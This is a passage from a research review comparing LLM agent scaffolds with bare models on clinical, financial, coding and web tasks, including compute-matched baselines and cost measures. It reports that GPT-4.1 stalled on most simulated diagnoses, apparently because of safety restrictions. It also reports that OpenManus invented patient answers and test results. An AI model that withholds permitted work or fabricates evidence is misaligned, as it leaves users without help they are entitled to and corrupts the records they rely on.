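*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenManus, an open-source agent system running on Llama-4, with Llama-4 alone. The two did not have the same information because only OpenManus could search the web, which might favour the agent.

Two of the tests were simulated consultations based on *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026). The model under test plays a doctor, and other models play the patient, supply medical test results and judge the diagnosis. The doctor has 20 turns to ask questions, order medical tests and commit to a diagnosis. Llama-4 "alone" therefore already works in a loop, reading each reply before asking the next question. OpenManus adds a second loop inside the consultation, with up to five steps of reasoning and tool use.

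| Test | Llama-4 (%) | Original OpenManus (%) | With a medical prompt (%) | With encouragement to use tools (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 214 consultations based on exam questions | 51.4 | 48.1 | 56.5 | 60.3 |
| 200 consultations based on hospital records | 21.0 | 24.0 | 28.0 | 27.5 |
| 862 hard multiple-choice questions | 23.2 | 30.3 | n/a | n/a |
| 222 questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 5.0 | 8.6 | n/a | n/a |

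None of the differences between the agent and Llama-4 in the consultations was statistically significant, but with about 200 cases in each set, the tests could easily have missed a real gain of several points. The agent's score on the first set varied by 12 points depending on the prompt, more than the gap between Llama-4 and any version of the agent. Llama-4 ran without comparable tuning, so even the best version's 8.9-point advantage combines the effects of the agent's design and its prompt tuning.

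Llama-4's score on the consultations based on hospital records is 24.0% in the paper's text but 21.0% in its table. The 21.0% figure is probably right, because it fits the table's confidence interval and the 7-point gain the paper reports for the best agent.

GPT-4.1 scored only 1.4% on the first set, but this is a poor measure of its medical knowledge because the model seems to have rarely committed to a diagnosis. On a related set of cases with images, it gave no answer within the 20 turns in 93–94% of cases, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its safety restrictions. The older GPT-4 scored 51.6% on similar consultations in *AgentClinic*. Comparing OpenManus with GPT-4.1 instead of with Llama-4 would have shown an almost meaningless gain of 59 points.

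The gain on the multiple-choice questions was significant. The questions came from public medical datasets, filtered to keep those that fewer than half of a panel of models had answered correctly. OpenManus used about 29,000 tokens per question and Llama-4 used 276, so each extra correct answer took many more tokens. Llama-4 took 0.08 seconds per question, which leaves almost no time for written reasoning. A chain of thought might have closed part of the gap without any tools. Because the datasets are public, a web search could also have turned up some of the questions with their answers.

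On 120 consultations that involved medical images, the original OpenManus did worse than Llama-4. It scored 19.2% to Llama-4's 25.0% when the images were provided at the start, and 17.5% to 30.0% when the model had to request them. Adding a specialised image tool raised the agent's scores to about Llama-4's level. Liu and colleagues suspect that poor image analysis and competition among the agent's tools caused the original's lower scores.

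### Reasoning models in an emergency department study

*A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series* (Gabrielli, Velardi and colleagues, 2026) compares a single model call with a multi-agent system, Vivaldi, on the same emergency department patient data. In the single call, a model received the patient's history, medications and vital signs and wrote an assessment. In Vivaldi, one model plays several roles. A triage agent calculates risk scores, a doctor forms hypotheses, a consultant criticises them, a coder runs analyses and draws charts, and a final agent writes the report. The doctor can repeat the cycle up to three times.

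Six clinical experts wrote 109 reviews, rating each explanation "yes", "partially" or "no" on several questions. Gabrielli and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and grouped the models by whether they counted them as "thinking" models:

| Quality | Thinking models, single call | Thinking models, Vivaldi | Other models, single call | Other models, Vivaldi |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
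| Factuality | 88.6 | 83.3 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Justification | 93.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 96.2 |
| Relevance | 95.5 | 81.0 | 87.0 | 97.4 |
| Trust | 90.9 | 83.3 | 90.7 | 93.6 |

The thinking models (Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did worse on all four measures with Vivaldi, while the others (GPT 5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and MedGemma) did better as a group. Gabrielli and colleagues suggest that a model that already reasons well internally loses focus when a scaffold imposes more reasoning on it.

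The evidence for this is limited. The scores imply only 22 reviews of single calls and 21 of Vivaldi's output for the thinking models. The 14.5-point loss in relevance is about twice its standard error, and chance could easily explain the other three losses. Each expert also wrote many reviews, which makes the real uncertainty larger. With two models in one group and three in the other, it is hard to separate the effect of reasoning ability from other differences between the groups.

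Vivaldi improved the estimates of how urgently patients needed care. The F1 score rose from 61.0 to 64.6 for the thinking models and from 40.7 to 65.4 for the non-thinking models. The single calls missed every patient in the most urgent category, while Vivaldi identified 30% of them, which is still too few to be safe.

Its perfect or near-perfect results on blood pressure averages and risk scores are less informative, because fixed code calculated those figures and a developer could paste the output into the prompt of a single call.

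### Fixed pipelines, loops and single calls on 19 tasks

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, testing one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in five arrangements on 19 tasks. Three arrangements shared the same tools: a hand-built fixed pipeline, a ReAct agent, and a "plan-first" arrangement in which the model wrote a complete program of tool calls before seeing any result. Some of the tools were ordinary code, and others were "pseudo-tools", separate calls to a language model that sees only part of the problem. The other two arrangements were a single call with a default prompt and a single call with a hand-tuned prompt, which often suggested steps to follow. The hand-tuned version sometimes needed a second call to extract the answer.

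The table shows the tasks closest to professional work, with scores as percentages:

| Task | Fixed pipeline | ReAct | Plan first | Single call | Tuned single call |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions about financial reports | 75 | 32 | 18 | 62 | 57 |
| Work in a health record system | 87 | 69 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical formulas | 81 | 82 | 75 | 60 | 86 |
| Medical scoring rules | 50 | 47 | 43 | 45 | 62 |
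| Airline baggage fees | 98 | 89 | 84 | 41 | 46 |
| US income tax | 50 | 15 | 43 | 11 | 55 |
| Basketball contract rules | 61 | 59 | 2 | 67 | 72 |
| Retail customer service | 52 | 56 | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 64 | 56 | 49 | 47 | 56 |

The fixed pipeline beat ReAct on 12 of the 19 tasks and cost less than half as much, $0.70 per 100 questions compared with $1.66. The tuned single call matched ReAct's average for $0.46, but it was useless for the health record and customer service tasks, which require a system to look things up and take actions.

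The researchers spent about six weeks developing the systems and tuned the pipelines on practice questions, but they ran ReAct with a default prompt. The result therefore reflects the value of a person working out a good procedure in advance, as well as any weakness of the loop. Better tools also helped ReAct. When a model derived new pseudo-tools from recorded runs, ReAct's average over eight tasks rose from 44% to 54%, though the cost rose about tenfold.

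The loop did the clearest harm on the financial questions. The prompt already contained the relevant table and text, so the agent had nothing to look up, and it scored 30 points lower than a single call with the same prompt. The pipeline's 75% shows that the tools themselves could help. Kumar and colleagues report that tool calls in the loops often failed because of errors in syntax or meaning.

### The value of seeing each result

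The plan-first arrangement has the agent's tools but commits to every call in advance, so comparing it with ReAct comes close to isolating the effect of choosing each call after seeing earlier results. ReAct scored 7 points higher on average and did better on 11 of the 19 tasks. The largest informative gains were 41 points in customer service and 20 points in the health record system. In both, the right next step depends on something the model can't know beforehand, such as a customer's reply or the contents of a record.

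Planning first often worked better than ReAct on puzzles with all the facts in the prompt. It scored 67% on tracking objects as people moved them, compared with 36% for ReAct, and it also scored higher on all three scheduling tasks. The average gap between the two is somewhat misleading because planning first scored 2% on the basketball rules task, where a single call scored 67%. That low score looks like a technical failure, and without this task the gap shrinks to about 4 points.

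Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025), in *Live API-Bench*, found modest gains in a similar comparison. They converted questions about 11 databases into tasks for a model to solve by calling tools. In direct calling, the model writes the whole sequence of calls at once, using labels to refer to results it hasn't seen. The ReAct agent makes one call at a time, for at most ten turns. They tested the same questions with three kinds of tool set: seven general tools that a model must combine, a larger set of narrower tools, and a very large set in which a single call is enough.

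| Model | General tools: direct → ReAct (%) | Narrower tools: direct → ReAct (%) | One call needed: direct → ReAct (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 2 → 8 | 4 → 5 | 24 → 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 → 6 | 0 → 8 | 42 → 42 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6 → 14 | 16 → 17 | 47 → 49 |
| GPT-4o | 3 → 15 | 9 → 12 | 38 → 50 |

ReAct never did worse, but most of its runs still failed. With the general tools, between 32% and 60% of runs got stuck repeating a step, compared with at most 5% when one call was enough. The models are from 2024, and current ones would probably get stuck less often.

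Some of GPT-4o's 12-point gain on the single-call tasks may come from the loop giving it another chance to follow the required format, rather than from planning. In direct calling, it tended to answer the question itself instead of choosing a tool.

### When feedback helps

A simple model explains why the same loop can help on one task and harm on another. Suppose that a first attempt is right with probability $p$. If it is wrong, the error shows with probability $s$, and the agent repairs a visible error with probability $r$. If the attempt is right, further steps spoil it with probability $h$. The change in accuracy is then

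$$\Delta = (1-p)\,s\,r - p\,h.$$

An agent that notices half of its errors, repairs half of those and spoils 5% of its correct answers would gain 10 points from the loop if $p$ is 50%. If $p$ is 90%, it would lose 2 points, because it has few errors to fix and many correct answers to spoil. This fits the losses on chemistry exam questions that the models could already answer.

The experiments give minimum values for these quantities. At Bayer, the agents scored an average of 26.7 points higher than a pipeline that failed on half the questions, so they must have succeeded on at least 53% of the questions the pipeline got wrong. On the financial questions, a single call scored 62% and ReAct scored 32%, so the agent must have failed on at least 48% of the questions the single call got right.

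Whether an error is visible depends partly on the environment. A database returns an error message when a query misspells a column name, but not when the query counts the wrong patients. Between July and September 2026, 36 people used Bayer's system for real projects, and Ziletti and colleagues report that the mistakes that mattered were in queries that ran successfully and returned plausible numbers.

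An agent can sometimes catch a silent error by running a check. One of the Bayer questions asks how many patients had blood glucose above 250 mg/dL, in a database that records glucose in mixed units. The obvious query gives no warning, but inspecting the values would show two different scales. In the Halden example, using the wrong column gave fourth-quarter revenue of $607.5 million, more than the first three quarters combined. Comparing that figure with the earlier quarters would have exposed the mistake.

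Simply telling an agent to review its work is less reliable. At Bayer, the instruction raised Sonnet 5's accuracy by 7 to 8 points in one agent framework but did not consistently help in the others, and it increased tool calls by 27% on average.

Some errors are visible but hard for a particular model to repair. In the emergency department study, GPT 5.2 kept writing ≤ in its code where Python requires <=, which caused a syntax error and another retry each time. The model took 478 seconds per patient on average, over 14 times as long as a single call, and the retries didn't necessarily improve the final report.

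### How the loop does harm

A loop can distract a model by filling its context with unnecessary material. An agent that already has the relevant record may still consult 13 tools, and each result can draw the model's attention away from the original question. This could explain the losses on summaries in *Synthetic Hospital* and the less relevant explanations from Vivaldi, though neither experiment tested it directly.

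Models also do worse when the same task reaches them in pieces. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared giving models complete instructions in one message with revealing the details over several turns. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task, mostly because the models became less reliable and less because their best performance declined. Once they made a mistake, the models tended not to recover. The study used conversations with a simulated user, not tool-using agents, but an agent's context grows in a similar way and retains early mistakes.

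Some agents make up information instead of waiting for it. In nearly every exam-based consultation, the original OpenManus asked the patient a question and then assumed the answer, or made up a test result it had never requested. A filter caught most of these fabrications, but in 70% of the consultations at least one got through and affected the diagnosis. Accuracy was still not significantly lower in those cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that the fabrications may have prompted the agent to gather more information.

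Instead of searching endlessly, a model can commit to an answer too early, which amounts to setting itself a shorter turn limit. In *AgentClinic*, cutting the consultation from 20 turns to 10 lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 52% to 25%, probably because the model hadn't yet learned enough about the patient. Extending the consultation to 30 turns also lowered accuracy, but only slightly.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tests models on logic problems that lack a known number of facts. Models stopped asking questions too soon more often when more facts were missing. One experiment therefore used problems with three missing facts and rejected any answer given before the third question. The researchers suggest that a rejection also signals to the model that it doesn't know enough yet, which may make it more cautious afterwards. A scaffold could enforce the same rule in professional work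 only if someone knew in advance how many facts a case required.

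## What the bare model can do with the same amount of computation

Even when an agent and a bare model have the same information, the agent usually uses far more computation. On the hard medical multiple-choice questions in the OpenManus study, Llama-4 alone could have answered each question about 105 times with the tokens the agent used. If a vote over those answers had matched the agent's score, the gain would have required neither tools nor a loop. Liu and colleagues didn't run that test. The 2022 ReAct experiments came closer than most later studies because they included a vote over 21 answers.

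An equal-computation baseline gives the bare model the same budget as the agent. The model can use it to reason for longer in one call, or to answer many times in separate calls that have no access to each other's output. When there are many answers, a fixed rule, such as a vote, picks the final one.

### Longer reasoning

The simplest way to use more computation is to let the model think for longer, but the gains often level off early. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested four models on questions that require several linked facts. On average, a single call answered 29.0% of questions correctly with a limit of 100 thinking tokens, 41.8% with 1,000, and 42.6% with 10,000.

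One reason for the plateau is that a model may not use all the tokens it is allowed. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote only about 250 tokens of visible reasoning per question when it was allowed 1,000. Another reason is that reasoning can't recover a fact the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without giving them sources. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed.

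More reasoning also made some models answer questions they should have declined. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers on one test rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors on that test were on questions it had previously declined.

### Majority votes

Self-consistency spends the budget on many answers instead of one long one. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and that each of $n$ sampled answers is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If $n$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

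$$P_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Taking a majority vote over several answers makes a model more accurate on questions it usually gets right and less accurate on questions it usually gets wrong. If each of five answers is independently 60% likely to be right, the vote is right 68% of the time (34.6% with exactly three right answers, 25.9% with four and 7.8% with five), a gain of 8 points over a single answer. If each answer is only 40% likely to be right, the vote is right 32% of the time, a loss of 8 points. With 15 answers, the vote is right 79% of the time in the first case and 21% in the second.

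When there are more than two possible answers, the right one needs only more votes than any other to win. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) defines winning this way and breaks ties at random. A model that is right 40% of the time can therefore gain from voting if its errors are spread over many different answers, but not if it always makes the same mistake.

The samples all come from one model and share its misconceptions, so their errors are correlated, which weakens a vote. Suppose the model's samples are right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 60%, but a vote over five answers is right 99% of the time on the first half and 16% on the second. Voting therefore lowers the average slightly, to 58%. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves a related worst-case result, that majority voting is not guaranteed to keep improving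 with more samples.

Nor can a vote supply a missing fact. If a model has never seen the accounts of Halden Instruments, 40 samples will give 40 guesses at its revenue, and any agreement among them only shows that the model has a favourite guess. Zhao and colleagues make the same argument in terms of information. If $A$ is the right answer, $M$ the trained model and $Y$ everything the model writes about a given question without outside help, then

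$$I(A;Y) \le I(A;M),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Further processing can't add information about the answer that the model lacks. It can bring out something that the model half remembers, which may be why voting raised PaLM-540B's score on HotpotQA from 28.9% to 33.8% in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, even though the model had no access to Wikipedia.

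### Repeated attempts with a checker

A reliable checker makes repeated sampling much more powerful, because one right answer among many wrong ones is enough. If each of $k$ independent attempts is right with probability $p$, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.4$, choosing among five attempts with a perfect checker succeeds 92% of the time, while a majority vote over the same five answers succeeds 32% of the time.

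Real checkers accept some wrong answers. Suppose each attempt is right with probability $p$, and the checker accepts every right answer and a share $e$ of wrong ones. If the model retries until an answer passes, that answer is right with probability $p/(p+(1-p)e)$. With $p = 0.4$ and $e = 0.2$, this is 77%, and allowing more attempts does not raise it. Automated tests can check software and proof checkers can check formal proofs, but nothing comparable exists for a legal memo or a treatment plan.

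Agents can still improve results beyond what a checker provides. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) compared several scaffolds with direct repair, a simpler method, on 26 pilot tasks. The most elaborate scaffold solved the most tasks, but it used much more computation to do so. Tools alone did no better than direct repair.

### How simple retries matched complex agents

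The best-known case for cheap baselines is *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), which re-ran three coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with example tests. When a program failed its tests, Reflexion wrote a reflection on the error, LDB debugged the code, and LATS explored alternative solutions.

The baselines were much simpler. "Retry" called the same model up to five times until a program passed the example tests. "Warming" did the same but gradually raised the temperature setting, which makes the output more random. "Escalation" started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure.

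Warming was not significantly less accurate than the best agent. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that earlier papers had not shown that planning, reflection or debugging caused the agents' gains, because none had compared its agent with these baselines.

The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, since it used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on short problems. It also doesn't show that a bare model matches an agent in general, because the baselines had a checker, which makes them small fixed pipelines, and most professional tasks have no checker. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether more complex methods would help on harder programming tasks.

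### Single calls and multi-agent systems

Most later tests with matched budgets have compared single calls with multi-agent systems, usually on questions that need no tools. They are therefore more informative about the value of extra computation than about a ReAct-style agent that can look things up.

Tran and Kiela compared a single call with five multi-agent designs. In the sequential design, a planner split the question into steps and several workers handled them in turn. In the debate, two models answered and then criticised each other. Every design had the same total allowance of thinking tokens. The table shows the average accuracy of three of the arrangements:

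| Thinking tokens allowed | Single call (%) | Sequential (%) | Debate (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The multi-agent designs clearly beat a single call only at a budget of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At the largest budgets, the single call and the debate were practically tied. The sequential design did better than a single call when the researchers corrupted 70% of the input, perhaps because working in steps helped filter out the noise. This advantage could matter for messy professional records, though random corruption only crudely imitates them.

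Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies of multi-agent systems. Five of them allowed a comparison of the same system with both a single answer and a baseline that sampled several answers. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it did not beat the sampled baseline. Across all comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average.

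These figures don't represent the whole field, because six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical tests of multi-agent systems. Most of the 53 lost gains were also so small that they could have been chance. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), one of the nine, argues in favour of multi-agent systems, and its two configurations were 2 points ahead on average with roughly comparable computation.

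*PACE* also gives a rule for comparing an agent with a baseline that uses a different amount of computation. If the baseline uses no more computation than the agent and does at least as well, the comparison rules out a gain from the agent's design. If the agent does better, the gain can be attributed to its design only if the baseline used at least as much computation. In an experiment with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, a debate among five copies scored 56.7% on general knowledge and reasoning questions and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982 tokens. The difference in scores is within the range of chance, but the vote did at least as well with fewer tokens, so this test gives no support for the debate.

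A design that fits the task can matter much more than the budget. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six frameworks that design or configure multi-agent systems automatically. On most tasks, a vote over five answers matched or beat them, sometimes at a tenth of the cost. The main exception was very hard mathematics, where the frameworks helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Half of the 14 final workflows that one framework produced ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers, which is close to self-consistency.

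Jwalapuram and colleagues then wrote a synthetic financial task in which the model had to find investors' transactions in long tables of share prices and calculate when each investor reached a target profit. GPT-5 scored 57.0% with a five-answer vote, while a system the researchers designed by hand scored 96.5% at a similar cost. That system used separate model calls to extract and calculate, and ordinary code ran the steps in order and chose the winner. It was what this report calls a fixed pipeline, so the result shows the value of a good procedure, not of a loop.

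### Extra modules compared with extra steps

The same question arises inside agents, because a developer can spend tokens on extra components or on letting a plain agent work longer. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) compared these options on 655 tasks in simulated websites, such as finding a product or managing a software project. Three agents had modules that learned from earlier tasks by storing workflows, writing reusable code or recording lessons. These agents could take up to 10 steps per task, while a plain agent could take up to 15.

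The table gives the success rates, with the average tokens per task in thousands:

| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain, more steps | 44.8% (73.6) | 32.7% (90.2) | 42.1% (95.5) |
| Stored workflows | 39.3% (99.3) | 27.0% (88.5) | 38.0% (115.0) |
| Reusable code | 41.0% (107.3) | 29.0% (99.8) | 40.2% (125.8) |
| Recorded lessons | 39.3% (82.6) | 24.6% (81.0) | 37.0% (101.9) |

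The plain agent had the highest average success rate with all three models and the lowest token use with two of them. On a separate set of office software tasks, it tied with the agent that recorded lessons, at 55.6%. Hajimiri and colleagues matched computation only approximately, because they controlled the number of steps, not the tokens. They also gave the plain agent a filter that removed duplicated text from web pages, so part of its lead may come from cleaner input.

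Results can be much worse despite extra computation. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) compared a single tool-using agent with a team of three on simulated customer service. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent wrote in a fairly long conversation, yet its success rate was 28 points lower on average (95% interval 12 to 44). Without this limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

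The team was handicapped because the agent that planned the work couldn't see the tool definitions, and only a quarter of its instructions to change a record went through exactly as issued. The experiment is good evidence that more tokens don't guarantee better work, but it doesn't show how a better-built team would do.

### What "equal" can mean

Researchers have matched tokens, money, elapsed time and the number of calls, and the choice can decide which side wins.

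A token count may include only the reasoning, everything the model writes, or everything it reads as well. The difference is large for agents because the scaffold usually sends the whole history again at every step. If the first prompt has $c$ tokens and each step adds $d$, then $T$ calls read

$$Tc + d\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. An agent that starts with 2,000 tokens and adds 1,500 per step reads 325,000 tokens in 20 calls, although its final context has only 30,500. In Yang and Shi's pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. They matched written tokens because a match on total tokens would mostly have penalised the team for rereading its prompts.

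The ratio is different when measured in money because providers charge less for *cached* tokens, which are repeated input they have recently processed. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and everything except new text came from the cache, the example agent's input would cost as much as about 60,000 full-price tokens, not 325,000. Yang and Shi found that ignoring the discount would have overstated the cost of one set of runs by 42%. A money budget can also include charges that token counts leave out, such as legal database subscriptions, web search fees and computing time for chemistry software.

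Kapoor and colleagues recommend using dollar costs for buying decisions but advise against using them in research on which methods work, because prices fall over time and differ between providers.

Measuring computation by elapsed time favours methods that run in parallel. A provider can generate 15 answers for a vote at once, but an agent has to wait for each result before taking its next step. The most accurate version of OpenManus used about 12 times as many tokens as Llama-4 in the consultations based on exam questions, but took only twice as long. In the industrial maintenance tasks in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single agents used 244,000 input tokens on decisions about work orders and finished in 145 seconds on average. Multi-agent runs on other tasks used 63,000 tokens but took 203 seconds.

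The number of calls is easy to match, but it is the crudest measure of computation because one call may process a few hundred tokens and another a few hundred thousand. Two systems with the same limit may also use different amounts of it, so *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports the share of permitted calls that an agent actually uses. Tran and Kiela's sequential design produced about twice as much visible reasoning as the single call when both used Gemini 2.5 Flash with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, but it was still less accurate.

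### Tokens per solved task

Any measure of cost should include failed runs, because the user pays for them too. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test on 642 software tasks, the median failed run wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one. Averaging only over successful runs would therefore understate an agent's cost. Dividing the total tokens from all runs by the number of solved tasks avoids this.

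Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, used this measure to compare three harnesses on 50 programming and system tasks. They ran two models in each harness:

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved (%) | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5, solved (%) | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Goose | 48 | 28,142 | 38 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50 | 841,201 | 46 | 843,286 |
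| OpenCode | 50 | 1,147,740 | 46 | 1,546,977 |

For the same model, tokens per solved task varied about 40-fold, while pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points. With 50 tasks, even the 8-point gap could be due to chance.

The 40-fold figure probably overstates the difference in cost. Goose's count averages only about 550 to 750 tokens per turn, which is very low for a program that sends a growing history to the model each time, so its counter may have missed some input. The OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK totals include cached tokens, which are cheaper. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the largest difference between harnesses running the same model was twofold, from 1.3 to 2.6 million tokens per solved task with Kimi K3. With GLM-5.3, there was almost no difference.

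### The cost of an additional correct answer

Tokens per solved task can make an agent's extra answers look cheap, because it averages them with answers that the bare model would have got right anyway. A buyer who already has the bare model needs the *cost per additional correct answer*. If $c$ is the average cost per question and $s$ the share of questions answered correctly, for an agent $A$ and a comparison condition $C$, it is

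$$\frac{c_A - c_C}{s_A - s_C}.$$

On the medical multiple-choice questions, OpenManus raised Llama-4's score from 23.2% to 30.3%, using 29,150 tokens per question instead of 276. The cost per additional correct answer was therefore

$$\frac{29{,}150 - 276}{0.303 - 0.232} \approx 407{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

Dividing OpenManus's tokens by all of its correct answers gives only about 96,000 tokens per correct answer. The larger figure is uncertain, since a rough 95% interval for the 7.1-point gain runs from 3 to 11 points, so the figure could be anywhere between about 260,000 and 1 million tokens.

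The result also depends on what the agent is compared with. GPT-4.1 scored 28.8% on the same questions in a single call, using 274 tokens. This suggests that a hospital could have got most of the improvement by changing the model, although comparing two different models doesn't measure the framework's uplift.

The ratio is not very useful when the gain is close to zero. In the exam-based consultations, the best version of OpenManus used about 1.7 million tokens per additional correct diagnosis, but the gain could have been due to chance. The original version used six times as many tokens as Llama-4 and made fewer correct diagnoses, so the ratio doesn't apply.

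### The case against equal budgets

Many buyers would reasonably object to a fixed token budget because they want the best attainable result. At an assumed price of 2 dollars per million tokens, 407,000 tokens cost about 81 cents. A hospital or law firm would pay that for a correct answer if it could tell which answers were correct. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which measures the dollar cost of a successful answer, also acknowledges that more computation may be worthwhile where errors are extremely costly.

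Another objection is that a bare model often can't make use of the larger token budget. Its score levels off, as in Tran and Kiela's experiment, while an agent can use the same tokens to read documents it has never seen. This is a good reason to accept other comparisons as fair too, but the equal-token test is still useful. If the bare model's score stops rising well before it reaches the agent's budget, and the agent still scores higher, extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

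Agents' performance can level off too. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that this often happened to standard agents because they didn't keep track of their resources. Telling them how much of their budget remained improved their results.

Success can also lead to higher costs. On a set of puzzle games in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the scaffolds that scored higher also cost more. Extra computation may have caused the higher scores, but an agent that reaches a new level also has another level to play. A strict token limit would stop such an agent while it was doing well.

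Voting and automated tests don't work for free-form answers such as legal memos. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests instead having the model write several drafts independently, then using one more call to read them all and select or combine them. A law firm could give this method as many tokens as its research agent uses, include the relevant authorities in every prompt, and have lawyers grade both sets of memos without knowing which system wrote them.

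## How the result depends on which scaffold and which model

Even with equal information and equal computation, a tester still has to choose which agent to compare with the bare model. A scaffold can suit one model better than another, so the more the uplift varies across pairings of model and scaffold, the less a result from one pairing applies to agents in general.

### Three scaffolds on the same questions

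The GAIA study by Starace measured these differences directly. Starace published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each. The questions call for web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The scaffolds were:

- ReAct, the standard loop, in a ready-made version from a public testing toolkit.
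- Planner-actor-rater, in which one model plays three roles. The planner writes a short plan, the actor carries it out with tools, and the rater accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason.
- Plan-then-execute, in which the model writes a full plan without tools, and a fresh prompt then gives the same model the plan and the tools. The executor still sees each result, unlike the plan-first arrangement that Kumar and colleagues tested.

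The table shows the percentage of correct answers at Level 2. A fault in Anthropic's web-fetching service ended many of the Claude runs early. Where a cell has two figures, the first counts those runs as wrong and the second leaves them out.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Plan-then-execute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 / 50.7 | 22.5 / 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 / 74.4 | 59.7 / 71.0 |
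| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 / 83.7 | 65.5 / 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The gap between scaffolds was largest for Opus 4.7, which scored 55.8% with ReAct and 83.7% with planner-actor-rater. ReAct was the weakest scaffold for every model except Haiku.

The 28-point figure is probably too high because it leaves out runs that failed when an agent tried to fetch a page whose address had dropped out of its context. This happens in long runs, which hard questions tend to cause, so the remaining questions are probably easier. ReAct used a different browsing tool and did not have this fault, so its score still covers all the questions. If every failed run would have ended in a wrong answer, the gap would be 14 points, so the true gap is probably between 14 and 28.

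Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. With the failed runs left out, this held at Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not at Level 2, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. The data can't distinguish between two explanations. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard, or the gap for Opus at Level 1 may have been small because it scored above 80% with every scaffold, which left little room for a difference.

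Chance alone will also produce a gap between the best and worst of three scores, because that gap can't be negative. GPT-5.5's 5.8-point gap at Level 2 could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference between its best and worst scaffolds runs from −1.6 to 13.2 points. The evidence that scaffold effects differ between models is stronger. Starace fitted a statistical model of success with and without the interaction term ($\gamma_{mh}$ in the earlier formula), and including it improved the fit far more than chance would.

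### What the GAIA study can't separate

ReAct had to steer a browser from page to page, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Its deficit therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. The tool-call counts that Starace recorded have the same problem. At Level 2, ReAct averaged 22.0 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for planner-actor-rater and 6.4 for plan-then-execute, but a browser that needs a separate call for each click would raise the count by itself.

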